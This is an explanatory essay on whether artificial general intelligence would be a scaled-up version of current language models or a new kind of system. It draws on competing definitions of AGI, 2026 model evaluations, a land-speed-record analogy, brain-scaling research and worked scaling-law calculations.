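# Whether AGI would be a new kind of system or a scaled-up version of existing machine learning

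## How current AI systems learn and what AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks, whereas a chess program does only one. Researchers disagree about how it relates to the AI of 2026. Some think AGI would be the current kind of system with more data and computing power. Others think general intelligence needs a mechanism that current systems lack. Judging between these views requires knowing roughly how developers build current systems and what "AGI" means, which is the less clear of the two.

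### From random numbers to a released model

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built around a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another, layer by layer. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Large models have hundreds of billions of weights. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

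Text enters the network as short chunks called tokens, with common words usually kept whole and rare words split into fragments. Each token has its own list of numbers, and these lists pass through a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. In each transformer layer, a step called attention computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. This is how a pronoun can pick up information from the noun it refers to, several words back. A small ordinary network then processes each position separately. After dozens of these layers, the network outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary.

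To train on the sentence "The cat sat on the mat," a network receives "The cat sat on the" and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It does this by giving each token a score, raising the number *e* to the power of each score, and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If there were only three candidates, a poorly trained network might give "floor" 50%, "roof" 30% and "mat" 20%. The loss, or measure of error, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, "mat". Here it is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. It would be zero if the network had given "mat" a probability of 100%.

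The network then updates its weights, using calculus to find the rate at which the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The same kind of rate can be found for each output score. It equals the token's probability minus one for the right token and the probability itself for each wrong one: −0.8 for "mat", +0.5 for "floor" and +0.3 for "roof". Consider one weight that carries an internal signal of strength 2 into the score for "mat". Its rate is −0.8 × 2 = −1.6, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight goes up by 0.16, and the score for "mat" goes up by 0.32. The matching weights for "floor" and "roof" go down by 0.10 and 0.06, which lowers their scores by 0.20 and 0.12. Given the same words, the network now assigns "mat" a probability of about 29%, and the loss falls to about 1.24. Real training uses the same arithmetic, but it takes far smaller steps, averages over many passages at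 once and changes the weights in every layer.

Repeating this over trillions of tokens is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the opening of a recipe, it writes the rest, but given a request, it may continue writing as the requester instead of answering. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of good responses, using the same next-token procedure, and then with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A person, a second network or an automatic check scores several of the model's answers, and the update makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. The goal changes from matching existing text to earning a high score, but the network and the method of adjusting it stay the same.

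After that the developer releases the model, and its weights stay fixed until the developer trains it again. The model can still use what a user types in a conversation, because that text is part of its input, and software around the model can save notes and include them in later inputs.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, fits this outline as far as outsiders can tell. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI credits the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a system to behave as intended). According to Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, Astra works through a problem in intermediate text before answering and can take in about a million tokens at once. OpenAI has not disclosed how many weights Astra has, so nobody outside the company can work out how much of the model's improvement came from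 size.

### What can be scaled

Developers can turn up four quantities without touching the design:

- model size, meaning the number of weights;
- the amount of training data;
- training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, which grows with both of the above and also with longer training;
- the compute spent while answering, for example on longer intermediate reasoning or on several attempts at a problem.

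A transformer scaled up a hundredfold still produces text one token at a time. Its weights still come from many small corrections and still stop changing at release. The claim that scaling is enough for AGI therefore means that AGI can be reached without changing the transformer architecture or any of these features.

### What counts as AGI

The term "AGI" is older than language models. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. When Legg proposed the term, the description that went with it already included learning to solve problems unknown to the system when it was built. Later definitions have mostly kept one part of the idea and dropped others.

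OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which one can imagine measuring. Some definitions count only money. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, lists one based on generating $100 billion in profit. In the Google DeepMind paper "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) object that some tasks we associate with intelligence have no clear price. They add that an economic test seems to require deployment, so a law or a cautious employer could keep a capable system from qualifying.

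Morris and colleagues measure breadth and level of performance separately. Breadth is the range of non-physical tasks a system can handle, including learning new skills. Level is how it compares with adults who have the relevant skill. An "Emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person on most tasks. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Exceptional" the 99th, and a superhuman system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rated the ChatGPT of 2023 "Emerging". They also placed other people's definitions of AGI on the scale, with most traditional ones at "Competent" and the one in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional".

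Burnell and colleagues have since broken breadth down into ten faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition. They would test a system on private tasks for each faculty and report the share of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The 2023 paper instead compared systems with adults skilled at the task. The new standard must be much lower for many specialised tasks, so a system could meet it without having improved.

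A third group of definitions is based on learning. The roboticist Murray Shanahan, whom Morris and colleagues cite, described AGI as AI that is not specialised for particular tasks but can learn to perform as broad a range of them as a human. François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC tests of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles, goes further and treats intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills.

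These choices directly affect whether AGI would count as a new kind of system. Both DeepMind papers explicitly focus on what a system can do rather than how it does it. By that standard, either a scaled-up transformer or a completely different machine would qualify if it performed well enough. A definition based on learning is less neutral. If "learning" means lasting change from experience, a model with fixed weights is ruled out by definition, and AGI would need something new. The same model may pass if learning includes picking up a new game from text in the input.

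### One system under three definitions

Astra shows why the definition of AGI matters. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, telling reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents an OpenAI test built from the representative work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. On an adapted version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On the standard Elo scale, a gap of that size means Astra would win roughly 44% of head-to-head comparisons with Sol. This small step back may not reflect lower ability, because Astra took 24 turns per task while Sol took 45, and it could simply have stopped sooner. A comparison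 between two models also cannot establish that one of them outperforms humans at most paid work.

Astra looks much stronger when judged by learning. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard surrounding software, which lets the model keep notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its reasoning between steps. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. These results matter if AGI is defined by the ability to pick up new skills. However, ARC Prize does not claim Astra is AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

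Breadth is the hardest to judge. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That would hardly matter under the charter, since eight-year-olds do little economically valuable work, but it could matter a great deal under Burnell and colleagues' scheme, which counts scoring below the human median on even one of the ten faculties as a significant weakness. However, they wrote in March 2026 that several faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, lacked good tests, which a full profile of Astra would need.

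In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked the claim against five families of definition, and it held only under the one based on task performance. He chose and scored the definitions himself, with no second rater, so the details deserve some caution, but the broad result that the answer depends on the definition is hard to dispute. A narrow enough definition can also make the answer nearly yes. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* counts only intellectual tasks done on a computer, leaves out most of what people do in their jobs, and concludes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" AGI.

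### The claim that AGI is already here

Some researchers think AI has already passed the threshold for AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already general. Agüera y Arcas still holds this view. As Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas reasons that although predicting the next word is nominally a narrow task, doing it well requires a great deal of knowledge about the world, so a system that masters language gains an open-ended range of abilities. Morris and colleagues accept the point about range but argue that a system must also be reliable, so a model that can attempt mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet qualify as AGI.

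The fullest recent version came early in 2026, in a comment in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy and linguistics to machine learning. They begin with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and drop requirements that no individual person meets. Erika Johnson explains in a University of California article that, on their account, general intelligence does not have to be perfect, master every field, work the way a brain does or exceed human ability. They sort the behavioural evidence for it into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. They conclude that current models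 meet the first two tiers, which is more than we ask before crediting another person with general intelligence.

Philosophers replying at Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were mostly unconvinced that it is. Tim Maudlin raised an old counterexample, a look-up table big enough to hold a good reply to every possible message. It would behave perfectly but have no intelligence. He thinks we infer intelligence in other people partly because we know they are built like us, and that using what we know about how a computer produces its answers is reasonable, not biased. This is a strong objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, but a weaker one to a definition like Morris and colleagues', which is meant to identify only capability.

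Daniel Story's objection seems harder to answer. The *Nature* article defines general intelligence by what humans can do, but when a critic mentions tasks that need a body, it calls the human standard anthropocentric. It can't consistently do both. Its treatment of learning has a similar weakness. In reply to the objection that children learn from far fewer examples, it says that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one. The two are equally skilled at chess, but for anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to acquire skills, the time each took to learn is the point in dispute.

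### Whether people are general

Another objection to measuring AGI against humans is that people are not general in the first place. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that evolution tuned humans for a limited set of tasks that mattered for survival, and that we feel general because we cannot perceive what we are missing. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, who has no chance against an ordinary modern chess program. In their view, he is good at chess only compared with other humans, who are bad at it.

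Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say nobody expects a brain to excel at everything, but it is general in the way a computer is, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues responded that people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

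That is surely right about all possible problems, but most of those interest no one. The chess example is less persuasive, because Carlsen's losses to computers show a limit on how well an unaided human plays, while Hassabis was talking about the range of things a human can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues concede most of that range, crediting people with an "incredible ability to adapt and specialize" within the tasks we evolved for. They propose replacing AGI as a goal with systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important we do, and can also learn to do useful things we can't. They would judge these systems by how quickly they learn.

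Chen and his co-authors use human limits to argue for a lower standard for AGI, which current models would meet, while Goldfeder and colleagues use them to argue for adaptability as the standard. Goldfeder's group also favours reaching that goal with a system built around an internal model of how the world behaves, so they link the choice of goal to the choice of design.

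## What the supercar analogy claims, and how to tell degree from kind

People who expect AGI to grow out of current AI often compare the two to a supercar and a family car, though the comparison has no known author. The supercar has a more powerful engine, burns more fuel and goes faster, just as AGI would use more compute, train on more data and perform better. Both cars burn fuel to turn their wheels, and both kinds of AI would learn from data by adjusting weights. The comparison therefore implies that AGI would differ from current AI only in degree. If they instead differ in kind, more compute and data would produce only a better version of current AI.

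### Where the analogy fits and where it misleads

The engine part of the analogy fits well. OpenAI built GPT-3 in 2020 with nearly the same design as GPT-2 but made it 117 times larger. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, called the design obsolete and the training method about as crude as possible. Even so, GPT-3 could follow directions and pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, which GPT-2 mostly could not.

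The analogy is weaker when it compares data to fuel. Training data partly builds the model by changing its weights, whereas fuel leaves a car unchanged. A model trained only on chess games can't write a letter, however many games it trains on. "More data" can therefore mean more of the same kind, which is like a bigger tank, or new kinds, which is closer to fitting new parts.

Top speed is the worst match for generality, which is about the range of tasks a system can do. A supercar is still only a vehicle, and making it faster won't enable it to cook a meal. Taken literally, the analogy implies that a scaled-up AI would do its old tasks better but gain no new ones. That understates what scaling can do, since GPT-3 did gain new ones.

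Range is hard to measure, though. In 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single transformer with 1.2 billion weights that could play Atari games, chat, caption images and control a real robot. Nando de Freitas, a research director there, said the game was over and only scale remained. Henney (2022), in *Scaling False Peaks*, replied by asking whether AGI is just a system trained on enough tasks. Gato was trained on 604. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* also asked whether the right number was thousands or millions, and whether anyone could list them. It noted that Gato generally did worse than models built for one job. Counting tasks seems the wrong way to measure range, because a long list doesn't show how the system would handle a task it wasn't trained on.

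The supercar analogy also assumes its conclusion, that AGI would differ from existing machine learning only in degree. An aeroplane has an engine and burns fuel too, but comparing AGI to an aeroplane would suggest a difference in kind. Both analogies illustrate a belief about AGI without giving a reason to hold it.

### Wheels and jets

The land speed record is more informative, because builders raised it in both ways. They first refined cars whose engines drove the wheels, then switched to jet engines.

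| Date | Car | What pushed it | Speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Railton Mobil Special | Wheels | 394.2 |
| 1963 | Spirit of America | Jet | 407.4 |
| July 1964 | Bluebird CN7 | Wheels | 403.1 |
| 12 November 1965 | Goldenrod | Wheels | 409.3 |
| 15 November 1965 | Spirit of America – Sonic 1 | Jet | 600.6 |
| October 1997 | ThrustSSC | Jet | 763.0 |
| August 2018 | Turbinator II | Wheels | 463.0 |

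Between 1898 and 1964, wheel-driven cars raised the land speed record from 39 to 403 mph. Their builders used electric motors, steam, piston engines and finally a gas turbine, but all of these turned the wheels. By the end the gains were small. Bluebird CN7, the last wheel-driven car to hold the overall record, was only 9% faster than the record holder of August 1939.

Air resistance and tyre grip make it increasingly hard for a wheel-driven car to go faster. Air resistance rises with the square of speed, and power is force times speed, so the power needed to push through the air rises with the cube of speed. Pushing Goldenrod's body through the air at ThrustSSC's speed would take about 6.5 times as much power as at 409 mph, not counting the extra drag near the speed of sound. A wheel-driven car must also pass all its driving force through its tyres, which have limited grip on salt. Once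 the force exceeds that grip, more power just spins the wheels, as the car site duPont Registry explains.

A jet pushes the car directly, so the grip limit largely disappears. Even so, the first jet mark in 1963 was only 3% above the 1947 record, and Goldenrod, with four piston engines in a row, narrowly beat it two years later. Three days after Goldenrod's run, Craig Breedlove drove a new jet car at 600.6 mph, 47% faster than the first jet mark, set a little over two years earlier. Progress with jets then slowed as well. ThrustSSC, the first car to break the sound barrier, was 27% faster than Breedlove's car 32 years later.

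Wheel-driven cars kept improving too. Turbinator II's 463.0 mph is 13% above Goldenrod's speed from 53 years earlier. Digital Trends' *At 503 mph, Turbinator II is the world’s fastest wheel-driven vehicle* instead gives a record of 482.6 mph in September 2018, which would make the gain 18%. Motor Authority reported that a later run at 503 mph didn't count as an official record because rain prevented the required second pass.

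Speed rose along one continuous scale even though the mechanism changed partway up, so a difference in degree on a measure can hide a difference in kind in the mechanism. Someone who looked only at speeds in 1963 would also have seen little sign that jet-powered cars were about to outpace wheel-driven ones.

Speed records couldn't settle whether a jet car was the same kind of thing as a car driven by its wheels. The FIA, the international motor sport federation, at first refused to recognise Spirit of America because it had three wheels and its engine didn't drive them. In December 1964 the FIA and its motorcycle counterpart agreed to accept the fastest vehicle on wheels, however it was propelled. Definitions of AGI based only on capability are like the later rule, because they don't consider how a system works.

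### What counts as a new paradigm

People who think AGI needs something different often say it needs a new paradigm. The term's current use comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn meant, roughly, an achievement that a scientific community treats as its model and uses to decide which problems to work on and what counts as a good answer. Most scientists solve puzzles within that framework. Results that don't fit it build up, and occasionally the community moves to another model and changes even the questions it asks.

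The economist Giovanni Dosi adapted the idea to technology in 1982. He described a technological paradigm as a pattern for solving certain technical problems with certain scientific principles and materials. Progress within a paradigm means improving a fixed set of trade-offs. The builder of a wheel-driven record car, for example, trades power against weight, grip and drag. A jet car doesn't push itself forward through its wheels, so its builder no longer has to consider driving grip. A useful sign of a new paradigm is that a limit everyone had been working around stops mattering.

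*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper about the path from AGI to superintelligence, describes the current AI paradigm as one in which developers pretrain large transformers on human-made data, fine-tune them in several stages and then freeze the weights. It distinguishes "evolutions" of this paradigm, such as better working memory, from "paradigm shifts", such as completely new architectures or training procedures.

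However, their dividing line depends partly on how many researchers work on a topic. They count it as an evolution if a large research community already studies it with frontier-scale models, so an idea could stop being a paradigm shift just by becoming popular. They also count continual learning (lasting learning after release) as an evolution, even though it would do away with the frozen weights that are part of their own definition.

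It seems cleaner to define the design by its core, a large neural network that gets its abilities from many small corrections guided by prediction errors or rewards. Adding a lasting memory to such a network extends the design, whereas getting the abilities another way replaces it. Swapping attention for a more efficient way of mixing information between tokens is a borderline case, but it looks more like an extension because the network still learns the same way.

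### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI researchers kept mistaking small successes for progress towards general intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) collects later examples, including descriptions of the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3 as first steps or steps towards something general. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

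The joke works because height is a continuum and the monkey does get closer to the moon as it climbs. But it can't climb past the top of the tree, and knowing about branches doesn't help anyone build a rocket. Similarly, someone can accept that intelligence is a continuum and still doubt that the current method reaches the far end.

Mitchell gives a reason to expect the method to reach a limit. Neural networks are prone to shortcut learning, in which they pick up statistical associations that give the right answer on the training data for the wrong reasons, and then fail when the situation changes. A network may therefore score well on a reading test without doing anything we'd call reading. But in 2021 Mitchell treated it as an open question whether more layers and more data would produce understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

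Her argument works best against systems like Deep Blue, which could only play chess. It is weaker against a language model that can write, translate and program, because breadth is part of what "general" means. A broad system may still lack something essential, but a critic has to say what it lacks.

Henney's objection is historical. In the 1950s, people thought translating Russian into English would need little more than a dictionary and some templates. In the 1960s, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proposed object recognition as a summer project for undergraduates. Henney compares these episodes to false summits, which look like the top of a mountain until the climber reaches them. He adds that growth usually forces a change in organisation. In his example, a small business can run on spreadsheets but could not grow to the size of Amazon by making them bigger.

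These cases are good evidence that researchers underestimate how far they are from a goal, but weaker evidence about how they will reach it. Image recognition, one of Henney's own false summits, did eventually improve enormously, through a technique that was decades old. According to Mitchell, deep neural networks had existed since the 1970s and took off around 2010 because of huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. So more data and computing power were part of the reason image recognition improved.

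### The scaling hypothesis

The strongest opposing thesis is the scaling hypothesis. In Gwern's version, intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning rules applied to varied experience at enormous scale. The complicated machinery that researchers expect to have to design would instead develop during training.

Gwern's explanation starts from the same observation as Mitchell's. Neural networks learn shortcuts first, because shortcuts are easy to represent. But a shortcut takes more storage as the data grows. Suppose a network has to predict the sum of two numbers. There are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 100 million from 0 to 9,999. Memorising the answers takes a hundred times as much storage for the larger range, while a procedure for adding digit by digit and carrying hardly grows. With a few thousand examples, memorising is the easier solution. With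 enough examples, a network of limited size can reduce its error further only by learning something close to addition. Gwern suggests that, in the same way, a model trained on enough different tasks does best by learning how to learn a task from examples.

Mitchell and Gwern agree that networks take shortcuts but disagree about whether scaling gets rid of them. Settling this requires testing models on problems unlike their training data, because on familiar problems a shortcut and a real method give the same answers.

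GPT-3 is impressive evidence for Gwern's view, since its new abilities came mostly from size, but it is only one step between two models. Gwern was also more careful than some of the hypothesis's supporters, writing that GPT was a big part of the picture of AGI but not all of it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, uses the term "scaling maximalism" for the stronger claim that larger scale could produce AGI with no fundamental innovation. He objects that scaling is a pattern in past results, not a law of nature, so improvement can continue for years and then stop.

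### A continuous scale of intelligence

Genewein and colleagues also treat intelligence as a continuum, but for a mathematical reason. They use a measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, both of whom are among the paper's authors. It scores an agent across every task that a computer could simulate:

score = Σ 2^(−K) × V

V is the agent's expected reward on a task, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simpler tasks count for more. For example, three tasks with lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits have weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that earns 1 on the first task and 0 on the others scores 0.5. A generalist that earns 0.6 on all three scores 0.6 × 0.875, or 0.525. If the generalist improves slightly on any task, its score rises slightly, and the scale has no threshold at which general intelligence begins.

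One problem with the measure is that its weights depend on which programming language defines the shortest program. Another is that nobody can compute the full score. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer can run it. Programs can approximate it and improve with more compute, though Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of compute for steady gains. Moving up a smooth scale may therefore take an impractical amount of compute. The same researchers report a fairly broad consensus that the current paradigm falls short of AGI. This is consistent with their continuum, because one scale can measure systems that work differently, just as a speedometer can measure the speed of a jet car.

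DeepMind researchers assume a weaker kind of continuity in another paper, on AI safety. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 407*, summarises the assumption as saying that development should be "locally continuous", with no massive jumps between one system and the next. This assumption is useful for planning safety tests, but small steps can still add up to a difference in kind, as they did in human evolution.

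### Apes and humans

Human evolution is the one known case in which something like general intelligence arose from a less general kind. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, was "one of degree and not of kind".

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues later quantified part of this by turning brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. They found that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly three times their estimate for a gorilla, and that about 16 billion of them are in the cerebral cortex. In 2009 Herculano-Houzel called the human brain "a linearly scaled-up primate brain" because it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size.

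The primate part of the phrase matters because rodent brains scale differently. Rodent neurons get larger as their number grows, so brain weight rises much faster than neuron count. By Herculano-Houzel's calculation, a rodent with 86 billion neurons would need a brain of about 35 kilograms. In primates, weight and neuron count rise at almost the same rate. Human brains could scale up because our ancestors already had a design that kept extra neurons small.

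A higher neuron count isn't enough by itself either. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, though nearly all are in the cerebellum and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex. Humans have more cortical neurons than elephants, but possibly fewer than some whales. Using a different method, Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that the neocortex of the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons, more than twice the human figure.

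Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli answered Darwin in "Darwin's Mistake" (2008). They accept that human and animal brains are biologically continuous but argue that the minds are not. Many animals can notice that two objects look alike, but people also reason about relations between relations, such as glove is to hand as sock is to foot, and about causes and beliefs that nobody can see. The paper reviews the animal experiments and argues that simpler strategies could explain the apparent successes. For instance, pigeons and baboons that had learned to tell "all the same" from "all different" seemed to respond to how varied a display was, without any concept of sameness.

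Later evidence is less one-sided. Smirnova and colleagues (2015) trained two hooded crows to match identical items and found that they could then match pairs by the relation between their members, with no further training. Even if Penn and his co-authors are right about the gap, we still wouldn't know what caused it. Relational reasoning might have needed a new kind of circuit, or it might have appeared once an existing kind grew large enough.

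Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about objects, space and quantity, but much better on social ones, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. Learning from others lets each generation start from what the last one knew. Genewein and colleagues think this cultural process, through textbooks, tools and other stored knowledge, did far more than genetic change to raise human ability in recent history. They separately credit the division of labour, pointing out that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow his own food.

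The difference between apes and humans is a poor guide to what happens when developers enlarge a language model. The number of neurons, culture and possibly brain circuits all changed in the human case, and nobody can rerun evolution with one of them held fixed. A language model also starts with a large part of human culture as its training data, so it already has much of the benefit that culture gave us. But it lacks the human way of adding to that culture, in which a person learns something lasting and passes it on.

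### Three views

The positions on AGI are easier to compare if we sort them by what they would keep.

- The scaling view keeps the whole current recipe, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and holds that more compute and data will carry it to AGI. De Freitas's remark about Gato is a blunt version.
- The extension view keeps the core but adds parts, such as lasting memory.
- The replacement view holds that AGI needs a different core design or a different principle of learning.

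Genewein and colleagues mostly fit the extension view, since they expect AGI to require some evolutions of the current paradigm, though they don't rule out a fundamental obstacle. Demis Hassabis seems to hold a similar view. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he thinks AGI could arrive within about four years, partly because he is increasingly confident that the industry has found the right technical approach. In an earlier interview, he said that models still lacked long-term memory and hierarchical planning, among other things.

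Yann LeCun and the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton are closer to the replacement view. Marcus is harder to place because he calls for a paradigm shift but wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Whether that extends the core or replaces it depends on which part the system relies on more.

Agreeing on a definition of AGI wouldn't end this dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. It helps to have tests whose results would differ depending on which view is right.

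### Three tests

| Test | Scaling view predicts | Extension view predicts | Replacement view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability: does more of an existing input buy the missing ability at a bearable price? | Yes, for every ability that AGI needs | Yes for many abilities, but not for a few such as lasting learning | No, gains flatten well short of human range |
| Missing part: does the gain need something the old design lacks? | No, the old design catches up with enough input | Yes, but the old core still does most of the work | Yes, and the missing part is the core itself |
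| Trend: does progress leave the old curve when the new part arrives? | No, it stays on the curve | Yes, for abilities that use the new part | Yes, a new design overtakes the old one as it flattens |

The affordability test matters because scaling can reduce error yet require too much compute to be useful. Suppose the error on some skill falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −*a*. Halving the error then takes 2^(1/*a*) times as much compute, which is 4 times as much if *a* is 0.5, 1,024 times if it is 0.1, and about a million times if it is 0.05. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. At that rate, halving the error would take one, five and ten years respectively, provided that anyone could keep paying for the compute.

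Marcus suggested in 2022 that the scaling view could fail this test if the world didn't have enough data or compute, or if some tasks didn't improve with scale. For the last possibility, he cited a test of implied meaning. If someone asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the answer is "I wore gloves", the listener should understand "no". The best model got 80.6% right, and for most models greater size made little difference. This result is too old to count against current models, but the scaling view would fail the test if an important ability showed a similar lack of improvement as models grew.

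The missing-part test is fair only if the old design gets the same extra resources as the new one. When a system improves after its developers add a part, the improvement may come from compute they added at the same time. In the land speed case, the equivalent test would be to give a wheel-driven car as much power as its jet rival, which would make its tyres spin.

The comparison is harder to apply to AI because software around a model can substitute for a part the model lacks. Suppose a model does far better on unfamiliar puzzles once that software preserves its reasoning between steps, with no change to the weights. The software could be a missing part, which would favour the extension view, or a convenience that a larger model might not need. Only testing a larger model without the software could show which interpretation is right.

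The trend test is the easiest to misread. Researchers should plot progress against inputs as well as dates, because a new idea tends to attract money, and money alone can speed up progress over time. Progress can also stall for lack of effort. Nobody raised the land speed record between 1947 and 1963, so part of the jump that followed may have come from people trying again. A new design may also show no jump at first, so the replacement view could still be right even if the systems its supporters favour do no better than language models for a few years. But those supporters should be able to say which limit the new design removes and which task should show the improvement first.

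## What more data and computing power do to a model

If the scaling view is right, a practical amount of additional data and compute will give models every ability that AGI needs. Researchers have no formula for how much each ability requires, but they do have one for the loss, and developers use it to plan large training runs.

### The scaling law

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights. They found that the loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute. Each tenfold increase in one of these cut the loss by the same fraction, as long as the other two were large enough not to limit the improvement. The exponent for compute was about 0.05, so ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11%. The shape of the network, such as its number of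 layers for a given number of weights, mattered much less.

They also concluded that a developer with more compute should spend most of it on a bigger model and only a little on more data. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher had 280 billion weights but trained on only 300 billion tokens. Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded instead that model size and data should grow at the same rate. To check this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher but a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

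Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the average loss per token, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because even a perfect predictor can't know which name a novelist will give a character. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a finite number of weights, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having finite data. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

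For Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163. They add up to about 0.247, the reducible part of the loss, and the total is 1.94. Ten times more weights would divide the size term by 10^0.34, or 2.19. Ten times more tokens would divide the data term by 10^0.28, or 1.91. That leaves 0.038 + 0.086 = 0.124, almost exactly half the original. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so halving the reducible loss takes a hundred times more compute. Repeating the step gives:

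| Weights | Tokens | Training compute (operations) | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.062 | 1.75 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 5.9 × 10^29 | 0.032 | 1.72 |

Adding weights without adding data would reduce the loss by less. With 1.4 trillion tokens, the data term stays at 0.163, so even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.85, which is worse than the loss in the table's second row.

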